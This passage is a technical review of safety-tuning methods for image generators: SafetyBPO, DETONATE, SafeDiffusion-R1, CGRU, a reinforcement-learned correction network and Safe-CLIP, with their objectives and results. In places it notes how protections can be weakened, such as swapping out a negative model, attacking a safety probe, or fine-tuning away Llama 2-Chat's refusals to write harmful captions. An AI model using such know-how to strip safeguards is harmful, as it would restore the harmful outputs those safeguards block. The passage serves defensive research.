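The experiments tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on Pick-a-Pic and scored the images with five automatic measures of appeal and prompt matching. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-DPO with the limit won 68% of comparisons with the standard version, averaged over the five measures. With longer training, the standard version's scores rose, then stalled or fell, and its images developed saturation and texture artifacts. The limited version's scores kept improving and then levelled off.

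Part of the gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5 may come from reducing the rejected image's influence. Fu and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.9 there, so when the two error vectors are similar, $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ is only about 0.1. That is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images alone, which did about as well, with an ImageReward of 0.66 against 0.62 for Diffusion-DPO with the limit. The evidence for the method is stronger on SDXL, where ordinary fine-tuning lowered all five scores, while Diffusion-DPO with the limit raised ImageReward from 0.90 to 1.03, slightly above the standard version's 1.02.

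It is unclear whether the limit would help safety tuning. In Fu and colleagues' runs, the error fell on both the rejected and the preferred image. This is harmless when the rejected image is only less attractive. But if the rejected image showed gore, the tuned model would be better at denoising gore than the original model, although it would have improved more on the safe image.

### SafetyBPO: a second model to steer away from

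*SafetyBPO* (Wu, Zhu and Zhang, 2026) uses bidirectional preference optimization, which trains towards safe images and away from harmful ones. The paper appeared in the Findings track of the CVPR computer-vision conference. The released code loads two tuned models, one positive and one negative, to generate each image.

The code builds on Diffusion-DPO and on Diffusion-NPO, an earlier method that trains a second model with the preferred and rejected images swapped. Diffusion-NPO uses this second model during guidance, in place of the run without the prompt. SafetyBPO most likely combines its two models in the same way:

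$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{neg}}(x_t,t)+s\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{pos}}(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{neg}}(x_t,t)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the guidance strength. Each denoising step moves towards what the positive model predicts for the prompt and away from what the negative model predicts. DUO used similar guidance to make its training images, but it steered away from the prediction for an unsafe prompt instead of the prediction of a negative model.

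This arrangement avoids some of the conflict that Fu and colleagues describe, because the negative model can learn harmful features without the positive model having to get worse at anything. But it also gives up an advantage of preference tuning, which adds no separate component that someone could remove. A user with the weights could put the original model in the negative model's place and lose part of the protection. The negative model would itself be a hazard if it has learned to favour harmful images. Wu has published SafetyBPO weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, along with a dataset called BPO-Bench.

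#### Prompts built from context

According to the supplement to *SafetyBPO*, a language model writes the training prompts in two stages. For each harmful concept, it first lists "triggers" of three kinds: settings where the concept typically appears, visual properties that go with it, and actions or relationships between people. It then writes a detailed scene that combines the triggers and names the concept. These context-conditioned prompts should give the generator more of the surroundings in which harm appears than AlignGuard's captions, which have at most 15 words.

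The language model next rewrites each harmful prompt as four safe ones of similar length and selects the best. It is instructed to keep the setting, objects and actions wherever it can present them harmlessly, which should make the two images match more closely than AlignGuard's do. It is also instructed to make the description completely positive and wholesome, so SafetyBPO, like AlignGuard, may train the image model to produce cheerful pictures in general as well as to avoid harm.

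Finally, the language model writes variants of each pair, changing details such as the number of people, their clothing or the background while keeping the safety category the same. The variants are meant to keep the trained model from overfitting to particular wordings.

#### Preferences between prompts

SafetyBPO also trains on preferences between prompts. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) uses such preferences for general alignment. For each image, the preferred caption is the correct one, and the rejected captions are versions that a language model has altered, for example by changing which objects are present. In the Diffusion-DPO loss, the errors $e^w$ and $e^l$ then come from denoising the same image under the preferred and rejected captions.

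Wu and colleagues tried image preferences and prompt preferences in both the positive and negative directions. Prompt preferences in the positive direction made the generator produce distorted images, so the final system uses them only in the negative direction and uses image preferences in both. Wu and colleagues argue that a preference between prompts only gives the model something to avoid and does not guide it in reconstructing a good image. The fault in the Diffusion-DPO loss may also contribute, since a model can widen the gap between two captions by denoising badly under one of them.

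The table shows the unsafe rates as they added these parts. The first four test sets come from published methods for finding adversarial prompts.

| Parts trained | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | SneakyPrompt | I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Positive, prompts only | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Positive, images only | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
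| Positive images and one negative part | 0.21–0.26 | 0.18–0.24 | 0.20–0.27 | 0.13–0.16 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Positive images and both negative parts | 0.16 | 0.075 | 0.074 | 0.036 | 0.11 |

The negative parts cut the unsafe rate from 0.26 to 0.11 on I2P and by almost 90% on SneakyPrompt's prompts. If a user disabled the negative model, protection might fall back towards the level in the row for positive images only. The ablation reports only unsafe rates, so it does not show how much each part reduces ordinary image quality. Wu and colleagues describe the effects on quality from example pictures. Positive image preferences alone sometimes caused unnatural poses and left some harmful details, and adding negative image preferences could remove too much detail. They judged the full combination best.

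They also show SafetyBPO beside AlignGuard and ESD on eight prompts, and conclude that the older methods often leave harmful elements in place or introduce artifacts. Selected pictures are weak evidence for ranking the methods. The I2P rates don't settle the ranking either, because SafetyBPO's 0.11 equals the rate that Liu and colleagues measured for AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the untuned rates were similar (0.38 and 0.36). SafetyBPO's resistance to adversarial prompts is stronger evidence in its favor.

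### DETONATE: hateful images and a kernel in the objective

Kaippilly Mana, Borah and colleagues introduced a dataset of pairs and a new objective in *DETONATE*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. The dataset covers hatred based on race, gender or disability, while most earlier pairs target nudity or a broad mix of harms.

Kaippilly Mana and colleagues filtered two public hate-speech collections by keyword and used about 25,000 hateful posts as prompts. For each post they generated ten images with SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Midjourney. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and two human annotators labelled the images as hateful or not. The human and machine labels agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). In each preference pair, the rejected image looks hateful and the chosen image, from the same prompt, does not.

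Pairing images this way doesn't require rewriting the prompt or editing an image. But two images from different random seeds, and perhaps different generators, may differ in much besides hateful content. The labels also cover only images that look hateful without their prompt, so they exclude an ordinary portrait that becomes an insult beside its caption.

The objective, which they call DPO-Kernels, adds a comparison of embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents a prompt or an image. In the notation used so far, training maximizes

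$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w|c)}{p_\theta(x^l|c)}+\gamma\log\frac{\kappa(e_c,e_w)}{\kappa(e_c,e_l)}-\alpha\big(D[\text{err}_\theta^w\|\text{err}_{\text{ref}}^w]-D[\text{err}_\theta^l\|\text{err}_{\text{ref}}^l]\big)$$

averaged over the pairs. The vectors $e_c$, $e_w$ and $e_l$ are the embeddings of the prompt, the chosen image and the rejected image. The kernel $\kappa$ turns two embeddings into one number for how similar they are. The last part compares the tuned and reference models' denoising errors using a divergence $D$, which can be KL or one of two alternatives, Rényi and Wasserstein.

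Penalizing divergence from the reference model on the preferred image should keep the tuned model from getting much worse on that image. It also discourages improvement, because the divergence grows whenever the tuned model's errors move away from the reference model's, in either direction.

The kernel term is simpler than it looks. The RBF kernel, which gave the best results, is $\kappa(u,v)=e^{-\|u-v\|^2/2b^2}$ with a width $b$. The logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves

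$$\log\frac{\kappa(e_c,e_w)}{\kappa(e_c,e_l)}=\frac{\|e_c-e_l\|^2-\|e_c-e_w\|^2}{2b^2}$$

If $b=1$ and the squared distance from the prompt is 0.8 for the hateful image and 1.2 for the chosen image, the term is −0.2. Raising it means bringing the chosen image closer to the prompt than the hateful one. But the prompt is hateful, so this works against the purpose of a safety pair. The term can affect training only if the embeddings come from the network being tuned, since a frozen encoder would give the same value at every step.

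The longer version of the paper, *DETONATE* (Prasad, Borah and colleagues, 2025), gives a different objective. (The first author is the same person under a shorter name.) It applies the kernel to the whole preference score, so an RBF kernel gives $e^{-z^2/2b^2}$, where $z$ is the log-ratio that should be large. With $b=1$, this falls from 1 at $z=0$ to 0.14 at $z=2$, so maximizing it would teach the model to have no preference between the images. The published results can hardly have come from that formula, and it is uncertain exactly which objective produced them.

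The effects are large. Toxicity is an automatic judge's score for harmful images, and lower is better. SAFREE is an inference-time filter that needs no training.

| Model | Toxicity, SD 1.5 | Toxicity, SDXL | CLIPScore, SD 1.5 | AQI, SD 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.347 | 0.20 |
| SAFREE | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.349 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.347 | 0.30 |
| RBF kernel, KL | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.425 | 0.79 |
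| RBF kernel, Rényi | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.465 | 0.80 |

(Kaippilly Mana and colleagues label the Diffusion-DPO row DDPO, a name that usually belongs to a reinforcement-learning method.)

All nine combinations of kernel and divergence have lower toxicity than Diffusion-DPO on both generators. The CLIPScores are harder to accept because they rise by a third, whereas a model that stops drawing what a hateful prompt asks for should produce images that match the prompt less well. Fu and colleagues' method, which trains for appeal and prompt matching, raised the same kind of score on the same generator by 0.012, about a tenth as much. One explanation is that the kernel term directly rewards closeness between image and prompt.

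The alignment quality index (AQI) measures how well the model's internal activations separate safe images from unsafe ones. It combines two standard measures of how compact and how far apart the clusters are. AQI may reveal weaknesses that safe-looking outputs hide, as Kaippilly Mana and colleagues argue, but a model can clearly represent the difference between safe and hateful images and still generate hateful ones. AQI rises from 0.30 with Diffusion-DPO to 0.80 with the best kernel version, while toxicity falls by only 0.06.

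The paper also checks for overfitting with a statistic computed from the tuned weights, where values above 2.5 suggest that a model will generalize poorly. The RBF kernel with KL scored 2.02, close to the untuned model's 1.82, but a wavelet kernel with Wasserstein scored 3.64. Testing on new prompts would be a more direct check, but the paper's description of its test set is confusing. The dataset has about 25,000 prompts, and the paper also describes a test set of 25,000 prompts held out from training. If the training pairs come from the same 25,000 prompts, the test set cannot be both that large and held out.

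### Evidence on safety and evidence on quality

SafetyBPO has the best evidence that a change to the objective makes images safer, because its ablation adds one part at a time and the unsafe rate falls on all five test sets. DPO-Kernels also lowers toxicity more than Diffusion-DPO does, but that result covers only hateful imagery and is hard to rely on because the formulas conflict and the test set is unclear.

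The evidence for Diffusion-SDPO covers only image quality and prompt matching. The same is true of *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, in which Kang, Lim and colleagues change how training updates the reference model so that generators align better with general human preferences. Applying Fu and colleagues' limit to DUO's or AlignGuard's pairs would add almost no computation. A test of this would need to measure both the unsafe rate and the error on the harmful images, because pushing the model away from those images less strongly could protect image quality but leave the model less safe.

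## SafeDiffusion-R1: reinforcement learning with a safety reward

The tuning methods described so far use image pairs prepared before training. Because these pairs stay fixed while the generator changes, they cannot correct a kind of harmful image that appears only during tuning. Reinforcement learning instead uses images the generator makes during training. An automatic scoring system rates each new image, and the next update makes high-scoring images more likely. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 safer, with a reward that needs neither image pairs nor a classifier trained to recognize harm.

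### Denoising as a chain of random choices

To make a good image more likely, the training program has to calculate how likely it was in the first place. The probability of a finished diffusion image is hard to compute, but that of the one denoising path that led to it is easy. At each step the denoiser's noise estimate determines a centre $\mu_\theta$, and the sampler adds random noise with a known spread $\sigma_t$. The point where the picture lands is therefore a random choice, and the logarithm of its probability is

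$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{const}$$

Adding these up over all the steps gives the logarithm for the whole path.

Suppose one value in the picture is drawn from a distribution with its centre at 0.50 and a spread of 0.10, and comes out at 0.58. Leaving out the constant, its log-probability is −0.32. If the finished image scores well, training moves the centre towards 0.58. Once the centre reaches 0.52, the log-probability of 0.58 is −0.18, so that value is about 1.15 times as likely as before.

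The basic version of this method is DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), which Black and colleagues introduced in 2023. It multiplies the push at every step by the reward $r$ of the finished image:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\; r(x_0,c)\Big]$$

The reward can be any number computed from the image, so it can come from a classifier or an outside program that training could not otherwise learn from. But there is only one reward for about 50 steps, so, as Lamba and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell whether an early or late step caused the problem.

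The method also needs a sampler that adds noise, because without noise there are no random choices to make more or less likely. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 normally follow a fixed path from static to picture, so researchers have to add randomness to train them this way. *Precise* (2026) compares four ways of doing so.

### Comparing images made from the same prompt

Raw rewards from different prompts are hard to compare. In Kumar and colleagues' training, images from harmless prompts typically scored 0.25 to 0.30, while explicit images scored below 0.08. Without some correction, the harmful prompts would dominate the updates. Kumar and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for language models. It generates several images for each prompt and scores each one only against the others in its group:

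$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\bar r}{\text{sd}(r)+\delta}$$

Here $A_k$ is the image's advantage, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\text{sd}(r)$ is its standard deviation, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose four images from one prompt have rewards of 0.87, 0.87, 0.87 and 0.99. The average is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.052, so the first three have advantages of −0.58 and the fourth has +1.73. Training makes the fourth image's denoising choices more likely and the others' less likely.

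The program reuses each batch of images for three rounds of updates, and two safeguards keep the model from changing too much on one batch. The first takes the ratio of each choice's current probability to its probability when the program made the image. Once that ratio passes a set limit in the intended direction, the choice has no further effect. Kumar and colleagues set a very tight limit of 0.0001 on either side of 1. The second safeguard is a KL penalty for departing from the previous round's model.

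All the images in a group start from the same random noise, so they differ only because of the noise added during denoising. Kumar and colleagues also train on only the last 40 of the 50 denoising steps. The first ten, which have the most influence on layout, change only indirectly, through the weights that all steps share.

Diffusion-DPO trains on preference pairs that each contain a safe image, so the model has an example of what to draw instead. GRPO has no such example and depends on the generator producing a better image by chance. On Kumar and colleagues' nudity prompts, the untuned model's average unsafe score is 0.99 out of 1, so hardly any image is safe early in training. The model must therefore learn first from small differences, such as one image being slightly less revealing than the rest. A yes-or-no judge would give every image in an all-unsafe group the same reward, so every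 advantage would be zero.

In Diffusion-DPO, a pair's influence fades as the model learns it, but GRPO's updates don't shrink as the model becomes safe. GRPO's advantages have the same spread whether the rewards differ by 0.5 or by 0.005, so a group of harmless images still pushes the model towards whichever scored slightly higher. This makes the two safeguards more important.

### A reward with a shifted target

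The standard reward for image generators measures how well an image matches its prompt, so a harmful prompt earns the highest reward when the image is harmful too. Reinforcement learning on that reward would make the generator more explicit. Leaving harmful prompts out of training avoids this problem, but then the model is not trained on the requests that matter most for safety.

Kumar and colleagues keep the harmful prompts and change what the reward compares the image with. They compute the reward with HPSv2, a version of CLIP trained on people's preferences between images, and scale every embedding to length 1. The ordinary reward is the dot product of the image and prompt embeddings, $z_I\cdot z_T$, which is 1 when they point the same way. The steering reward adds three steps.

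1. Before training, the program averages the embeddings of a few safe descriptions and of a few unsafe ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the safety direction $v$.
2. For each prompt, it computes $z_T\cdot v$. A negative result marks the prompt as unsafe.
3. For an unsafe prompt, it adds $\alpha v$ to the prompt's embedding, rescales the sum to length 1, and compares the image with this shifted target. Harmless prompts keep the ordinary reward.

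The generator still receives the original prompt. Only the reward uses the shifted version.

For example, let the safety direction be $(1, 0)$, the prompt's embedding $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and the strength $\alpha = 0.5$. The dot product of the embedding and the safety direction is −0.6, so the prompt counts as unsafe. Adding $(0.5, 0)$ to the embedding gives $(-0.1, 0.8)$, and rescaling to unit length gives a target of about $(-0.12, 0.99)$.

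| Image | Embedding | Ordinary reward | Steering reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, matches the prompt exactly | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Safe version of the same scene | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Safe but unrelated | (1, 0) | −0.60 | −0.12 |

The first two images swap ranks, so GRPO now trains the generator towards the safe version. The unrelated picture still scores badly because the shift preserves most of the prompt's meaning. The steering reward therefore trains the model to stay close to the request, as a well-matched safe counterpart does in a preference pair.

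Written out, the steering reward is

$$r=\frac{z_I\cdot z_T+\alpha\,(z_I\cdot v)}{\|z_T+\alpha v\|}$$

The denominator is the same for every image made from one prompt, so it cancels when GRPO compares images within the group. This leaves the match with the prompt plus $\alpha$ times the image's position along the safety direction. SC-DPO labels its pairs with the same kind of combined score. Here $\alpha$ is the weight on safety, and the score has the same weakness as SC-DPO's. In the example, the explicit and safe images tie at $\alpha = 1/3$, and the explicit one scores higher at any lower $\alpha$.

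The test for unsafe prompts depends on the wording, so an innocent-looking prompt of the kind common in I2P could pass as safe and keep the ordinary reward. This matters little for the nudity prompts that Kumar and colleagues trained on, which describe the content openly, but it could matter for subtler kinds of harm. It is also unclear whether the released system uses the test, because the formula in the paper includes it but the printed algorithm shifts the target for every prompt.

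SafeDiffusion-R1 uses HPSv2, a learned reward model, so any errors in HPSv2's judgements enter the training. Kumar and colleagues describe the method as needing no learned reward model, though this is true only in that they did not train one for safety. *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025) warns that a closely related version, HPS-v2.1, is prone to gaming when it is the only reward.

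### Training and safety results

Kumar and colleagues trained the main model on about 1,900 prompts asking for nudity, written with the language model Grok, and more than 7,100 harmless prompts that test whether a generator gets the number, position and colour of objects right. For one experiment they also used more than 30,000 prompts from AlignGuard's dataset. They trained a rank-4 LoRA adapter with about 2.4 million weights, less than 0.3% of the denoiser's 860 million. The paper gives the group size as both 4 and 16 images per prompt, though the appendix lists 16 for the main experiments.

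A full run took about 72 GPU-hours, or nine hours if the work was spread evenly over the eight graphics cards. AlignGuard's seven adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 took about 14 hours on one card, so reinforcement learning used about five times as many GPU-hours, although the cards may not be equally fast. The difference is not surprising, because the program has to generate each training image in 50 steps before learning from it.

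According to the abstract, the method cut nudity detections on I2P from 646 to 15 and inappropriate content from 48.9% to 18.07%. The 18.07% comes from the main model, which uses both safe and unsafe descriptions to define the safety direction, while the 15 detections come from a variant that uses only unsafe ones. The table shows both models. Its first row gives NudeNet's count of exposed body parts, and the other rows give the percentage of images flagged by Q16.

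| I2P test | Untuned | Main model | Unsafe descriptions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed body parts | 646 | 31 | 15 |
| Hate | 44.2 | 16.0 | 30.7 |
| Harassment | 37.5 | 25.1 | 39.6 |
| Violence | 46.3 | 17.3 | 32.0 |
| Self-harm | 47.9 | 15.9 | 36.8 |
| Sexual | 60.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Shocking | 59.5 | 14.6 | 26.2 |
| Illegal activity | 40.0 | 26.0 | 40.4 |
| Overall | 48.9 | 18.07 | 33.43 |

The main model is better than the variant. The variant has 15 nudity detections to the main model's 31, but feet, bellies and armpits account for 12 of the 15 and 27 of the 31. For breasts, genitals and buttocks alone, the untuned model has 304 detections, the main model 4 and the variant 3. The variant's levels of harassment and illegal activity are also slightly higher than the untuned model's.

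Kumar and colleagues emphasize that training on nudity prompts also reduced violence, hate and self-harm, which they had not targeted. The safe descriptions probably explain part of this, because one specifies a non-violent image and another specifies no gore or weapons, so the safety direction already covered more than nudity. The variant without those descriptions generalized much less well, which fits this explanation.

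The reward did not include NudeNet or Q16, so the results do not just repeat the training score. However, Q16 and HPSv2 are both built on CLIP and may make some of the same errors. Kumar and colleagues also tested the model on about 2,250 other nudity prompts with nine samplers, including some that add no noise. The unsafe score fell close to zero with every sampler. Grok generated both these prompts and the training prompts, so this test mainly shows that the result does not depend on the sampler. The tests do not include adversarial prompts. On ordinary prompts, the tuned model placed and combined objects better than the original, but its FID got worse.

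The results don't establish that reinforcement learning beats training on fixed pairs. Kumar and colleagues give AlignGuard an overall rate of 19.82%, less than two points above their own. They list AlignGuard's rates for only five of the seven categories, and all five, from 20.7% to 33.3%, are higher than its overall rate. Their nudity count for AlignGuard comes from Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead of 1.4. A fair test would train both methods on the same generator with the same prompts.

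### Classifiers and vision-language models as judges

A safety classifier is the more obvious source of reward. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues, 2026) uses a public detector of sexual content and sets the reward to 1 minus the probability it gives that an image is unsafe. Because this reward doesn't depend on the prompt, it can't conflict with it. But it also gives the model no reason to follow the prompt, since any harmless image scores close to 1.

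The method, CGRU, gets only one reward, at the end, so it adds a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from the half-finished image. The advantage of a step is the actual reward minus the critic's prediction. Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 when the image is still mostly noise and 0.85 near the end, and the finished image scores 0.9. The early step has an advantage of 0.6 and the late one 0.05, so the update concentrates on choices made before the outcome was clear. The critic does not have to be very accurate to help. In a test on a 20-class object problem, it identified the right reward level from noisy images 43% of the time, or 30% when it was not given the step number.

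Vysotskyi and colleagues used their method, CGRU, to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 in two to five hours on one graphics card. They tested it with NudeNet, which was not part of the reward. On I2P, NudeNet detected 40 exposed body parts, compared with 743 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. SafeDiffusion-R1 had 31 detections, of which 4 were breasts, genitals or buttocks, compared with 26 of CGRU's 40. The two studies are only roughly comparable, since the CGRU study reports 743 detections for untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SafeDiffusion-R1 reports 646. A published attack that optimizes prompts to bring nudity back succeeded against CGRU 9.67% of the time. Vysotskyi and colleagues warn that a poor detector could lead to reward gaming, and that the model may be avoiding the unwanted content while still being able to produce it.

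A vision-language model can judge more kinds of harm, because developers can describe what to look for in words. Kumar and colleagues tried this by adding a fixed penalty of −5 whenever one such model, LLaVA, judged that an image matched an unsafe description. Adding the penalty made one of their simpler rewards safer, but it did not match the steering reward. Part of the reason may be that a large penalty hides smaller reward differences in GRPO. If four images have CLIP rewards of 0.25, 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25, and the last one also gets the penalty, the advantages are 0.57, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. The penalty almost erases the differences in how well the first three match the prompt, so training on that group mostly teaches the model to avoid the flagged image.

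Any such reward requires a judge that reliably recognizes the unwanted content. *EraseFlow* (2025) treats the lack of reliable judges for arbitrary visual concepts as a central obstacle to removing those concepts by this kind of training, and aligns the denoising paths directly instead of using a reward. These studies probably concentrate on nudity partly because it has several well-tested detectors.

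### Steering a frozen generator

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) keeps the generator's weights frozen and trains a separate network of about 0.8 million weights to monitor and correct the denoising process. Every five steps of the 50-step process, the network receives summary statistics of the partly denoised image and the noise estimate, along with an estimate of how unsafe the image is becoming.

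That estimate comes from a safety probe. At any step, the denoiser's noise estimate can be converted into a guess at the finished image, and the guess is close to the final picture by about the last 15 steps. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) relies on the same kind of guess. Han and Lee scored such guesses from 5,000 generations with a weighted mix of NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service, then trained the probe to predict the score directly, which avoids running the full classifiers during generation.

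The network's only decision is a number $a_t$ between 0 and 1, the strength of the correction:

$$\tilde\epsilon_t=\epsilon_t^{\text{base}}-3\,a_t\,d_t$$

The vector $d_t$ contains the part of the prompt's influence that points in the same direction as an unsafe concept. Suppose the prompt moves one value of the noise estimate by 0.3, and the unsafe concept moves it by 0.2 in the same direction. Guidance at the usual strength of 7.5 raises the prompt's push to 2.25, and a full-strength correction subtracts $3\times0.2=0.6$. The correction is zero where the two push in opposite directions or the unsafe push is very small.

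Han and Lee trained this network with two kinds of reward. After each correction, it earns a reward for lowering the probe's unsafe score, minus penalties for the strength used and for moving away from the uncorrected image. At the end, it earns a reward for the finished image's aesthetic score and match with the prompt, minus the image's unsafe score. The match uses the original prompt, so the conflict that Kumar and colleagues set out to avoid remains. It should have little effect, because CLIP scores usually differ by a few hundredths between images and have a weight of 0.5, while the unsafe score can range from 0 to 1. When Han and Lee removed the step-by-step reward, the unsafe rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 0.19 to 0.31, which supports giving feedback during denoising.

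SafeDiffusion-R1 used 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 harmless captions for training, then 647 other I2P prompts and adversarial versions of them for testing. The table shows unsafe rates measured first by the classifiers that supplied the training reward and then by Q16, which was not part of that reward.

| Generator and prompts | Untuned | Corrected | Untuned, Q16 | Corrected, Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
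| SD 1.5, I2P | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| SD 1.5, adversarial | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| SD 2.0, I2P | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| SD 2.0, adversarial | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| SD 3.0, I2P | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| SD 3.0, adversarial | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The two sets of rates agree to within 0.01 for the corrected models, so the network shows no sign of having learned to exploit the classifiers it trained on. The rates are still high, at roughly one image in five. On ordinary I2P prompts, the method improves little or not at all on SAFREE, the inference-time filter, and the main table shows a tie on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.0. Han and Lee's category breakdown and ablation both imply 0.19 for version 1.5 instead of 0.21, which would put their method two points ahead there. Its advantage on adversarial prompts is clearer, at two to four points.

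The approach does best against an attacker who interferes partway through generation, after any check on the prompt has finished. On sexual prompts, early interference raised the corrected model's unsafe rate from 0.19 to 0.28, and late interference raised it to 0.48, when few steps were left to repair the picture. SAFREE's rates were 0.62 and 0.63. Attacks aimed at the probe or the whole correction loop raised the unsafe rate to between 0.31 and 0.35, so an attacker who knows about the defence can weaken it.

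Checking more often lowers the unsafe rate but takes longer. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, checking at every step gave an unsafe rate of 0.17 and took 4.35 seconds per image, while checking every five steps gave 0.21 and took 2.05 seconds. On Stable Diffusion 3.0, Han and Lee chose to check every four steps, although checking every three steps gave a rate of 0.17 instead of 0.23 and took only about a quarter of a second longer.

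Because the correction network is separate from the generator, anyone with the weights can run the generator without it, just as they can run Stable Diffusion without its safety checker. Han and Lee also note that a single strength setting along one direction may not be enough when a prompt combines several kinds of harm.

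## Safe-CLIP and its successors: changing the text encoder instead of the image network

Nearly all the systems described so far change the denoiser's weights, but safety tuning can also change the text encoder. The denoiser receives the prompt only as an embedding from the encoder, so if an unsafe prompt had roughly the same embedding as a harmless one, the unchanged denoiser would generate a harmless image. The encoder has fewer weights than the denoiser, and because other systems use the same encoder, one change could make several of them safer.

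Tuning the text encoder changes only how the prompt is encoded, so the denoiser can still draw everything it could before. DUO instead tunes the denoiser and freezes its cross-attention layers, which take in the prompt, to keep attackers from getting around the tuning with new wording.

### How Safe-CLIP's unsafe captions were written

Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, were among the first to tune the text encoder, rather than the image network, for safety. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder. To tune CLIP, they built the ViSU (Visual Safe-Unsafe) dataset. Each of its 165,000 entries contains an ordinary photograph from COCO, its caption, an unsafe version of the caption and an unsafe image.

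ViSU starts with real photographs and their human-written captions and adds unsafe versions of the captions, whereas AlignGuard's language model wrote harmful captions first and then made them safe. ViSU's unsafe captions come from Llama 2-Chat, a language model that its developers had trained to refuse such requests. Poppi and colleagues undid that training by fine-tuning the model on 100 hand-checked pairs of safe and unsafe sentences.

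They then used direct preference optimization to make the model better at writing harmful captions. The model wrote two unsafe versions of each caption, which were ranked by their CLIP similarity to the original caption, plus 1 if GPT-3.5 judged the version harmful. Two versions of the same caption rarely differ in similarity by as much as 1, so a harmful version nearly always ranks above a harmless one, and similarity decides the ranking when both or neither are harmful. GPT-3.5 judged 9.3% of the original model's captions harmful, 75.0% after the first stage and 79.1% after direct preference optimization.

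A version of SDXL tuned for explicit content then generated an image from each unsafe caption. Twenty volunteers checked 1,000 sets and judged 89.6% of these captions unsafe, but only 73.2% of the images generated from them. More than a quarter of the images labelled unsafe were therefore probably not unsafe. Poppi and colleagues kept the language model private and share only the text half of ViSU, with verified researchers.

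### Redirecting and preserving

Safe-CLIP does not use a preference loss. Write $T$ for the text encoder in training, $T_0$ for a frozen copy and $V_0$ for the frozen image encoder. For an unsafe caption $t^*$ whose safe counterparts are the caption $t$ and the photograph $v$, the redirecting loss is

$$-\cos\big(T(t^*),T_0(t)\big)\;-\;\log\frac{e^{\cos(T(t^*),V_0(v))/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(T(t^*),V_0(v_j))/\tau}}$$

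The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The first term moves the unsafe caption's embedding toward the original encoder's embedding of the safe caption. The second brings it closer to the matching photograph than to the other photographs $v_j$ in the training batch, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates them. A symmetric term, omitted here, compares each photograph with all the captions.

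The preserving loss is the same expression with the safe caption $t$ in place of $t^*$. It keeps the embeddings of safe captions where they were, which matters because the denoiser learned to generate images from the original encoder's output. Both captions have the same target, so an ideal encoder would no longer distinguish between them. Poppi and colleagues tuned CLIP's image encoder in the same way for image search and captioning, but an image generator uses only the text encoder.

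Safe-CLIP tested its tuned encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating five images from each test prompt. The share of images flagged as unsafe by Q16 or NudeNet fell from 35.7% to 22.2% on I2P (a relative reduction of about 38%) and from 26.2% to 3.6% on ViSU's test prompts (about 86%). The same language model generated ViSU's training and test captions, and most of the test captions are openly harmful. GPT-3.5 classified only 13.9% of I2P's prompts as harmful, so the encoder often has little harmful wording to act on.

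On I2P's sexual prompts, the Safe-CLIP encoder did slightly better than ESD, an erasure method trained specifically to remove nudity (15.9% against 17.7%). At its strongest setting, Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers each image away from a written list of unsafe concepts, did better than Safe-CLIP, with 13.5% on the full set. Adding the tuned encoder lowered that only to 13.0%, and with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its own tuned encoder, the combination was worse than guidance alone (16.6% against 12.4%). Poppi and colleagues suggest that strong guidance does not combine well with the changed embeddings. This may be because the guidance encodes its list of unsafe concepts with the same text encoder. If the encoder maps those words to something harmless, the guidance steers away from the wrong thing.

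Ordinary images got slightly worse. FID on COCO captions rose from 14.7 to 15.7, and the similarity between image and caption fell from 0.266 to 0.259.

### SafeR-CLIP: the nearest safe target

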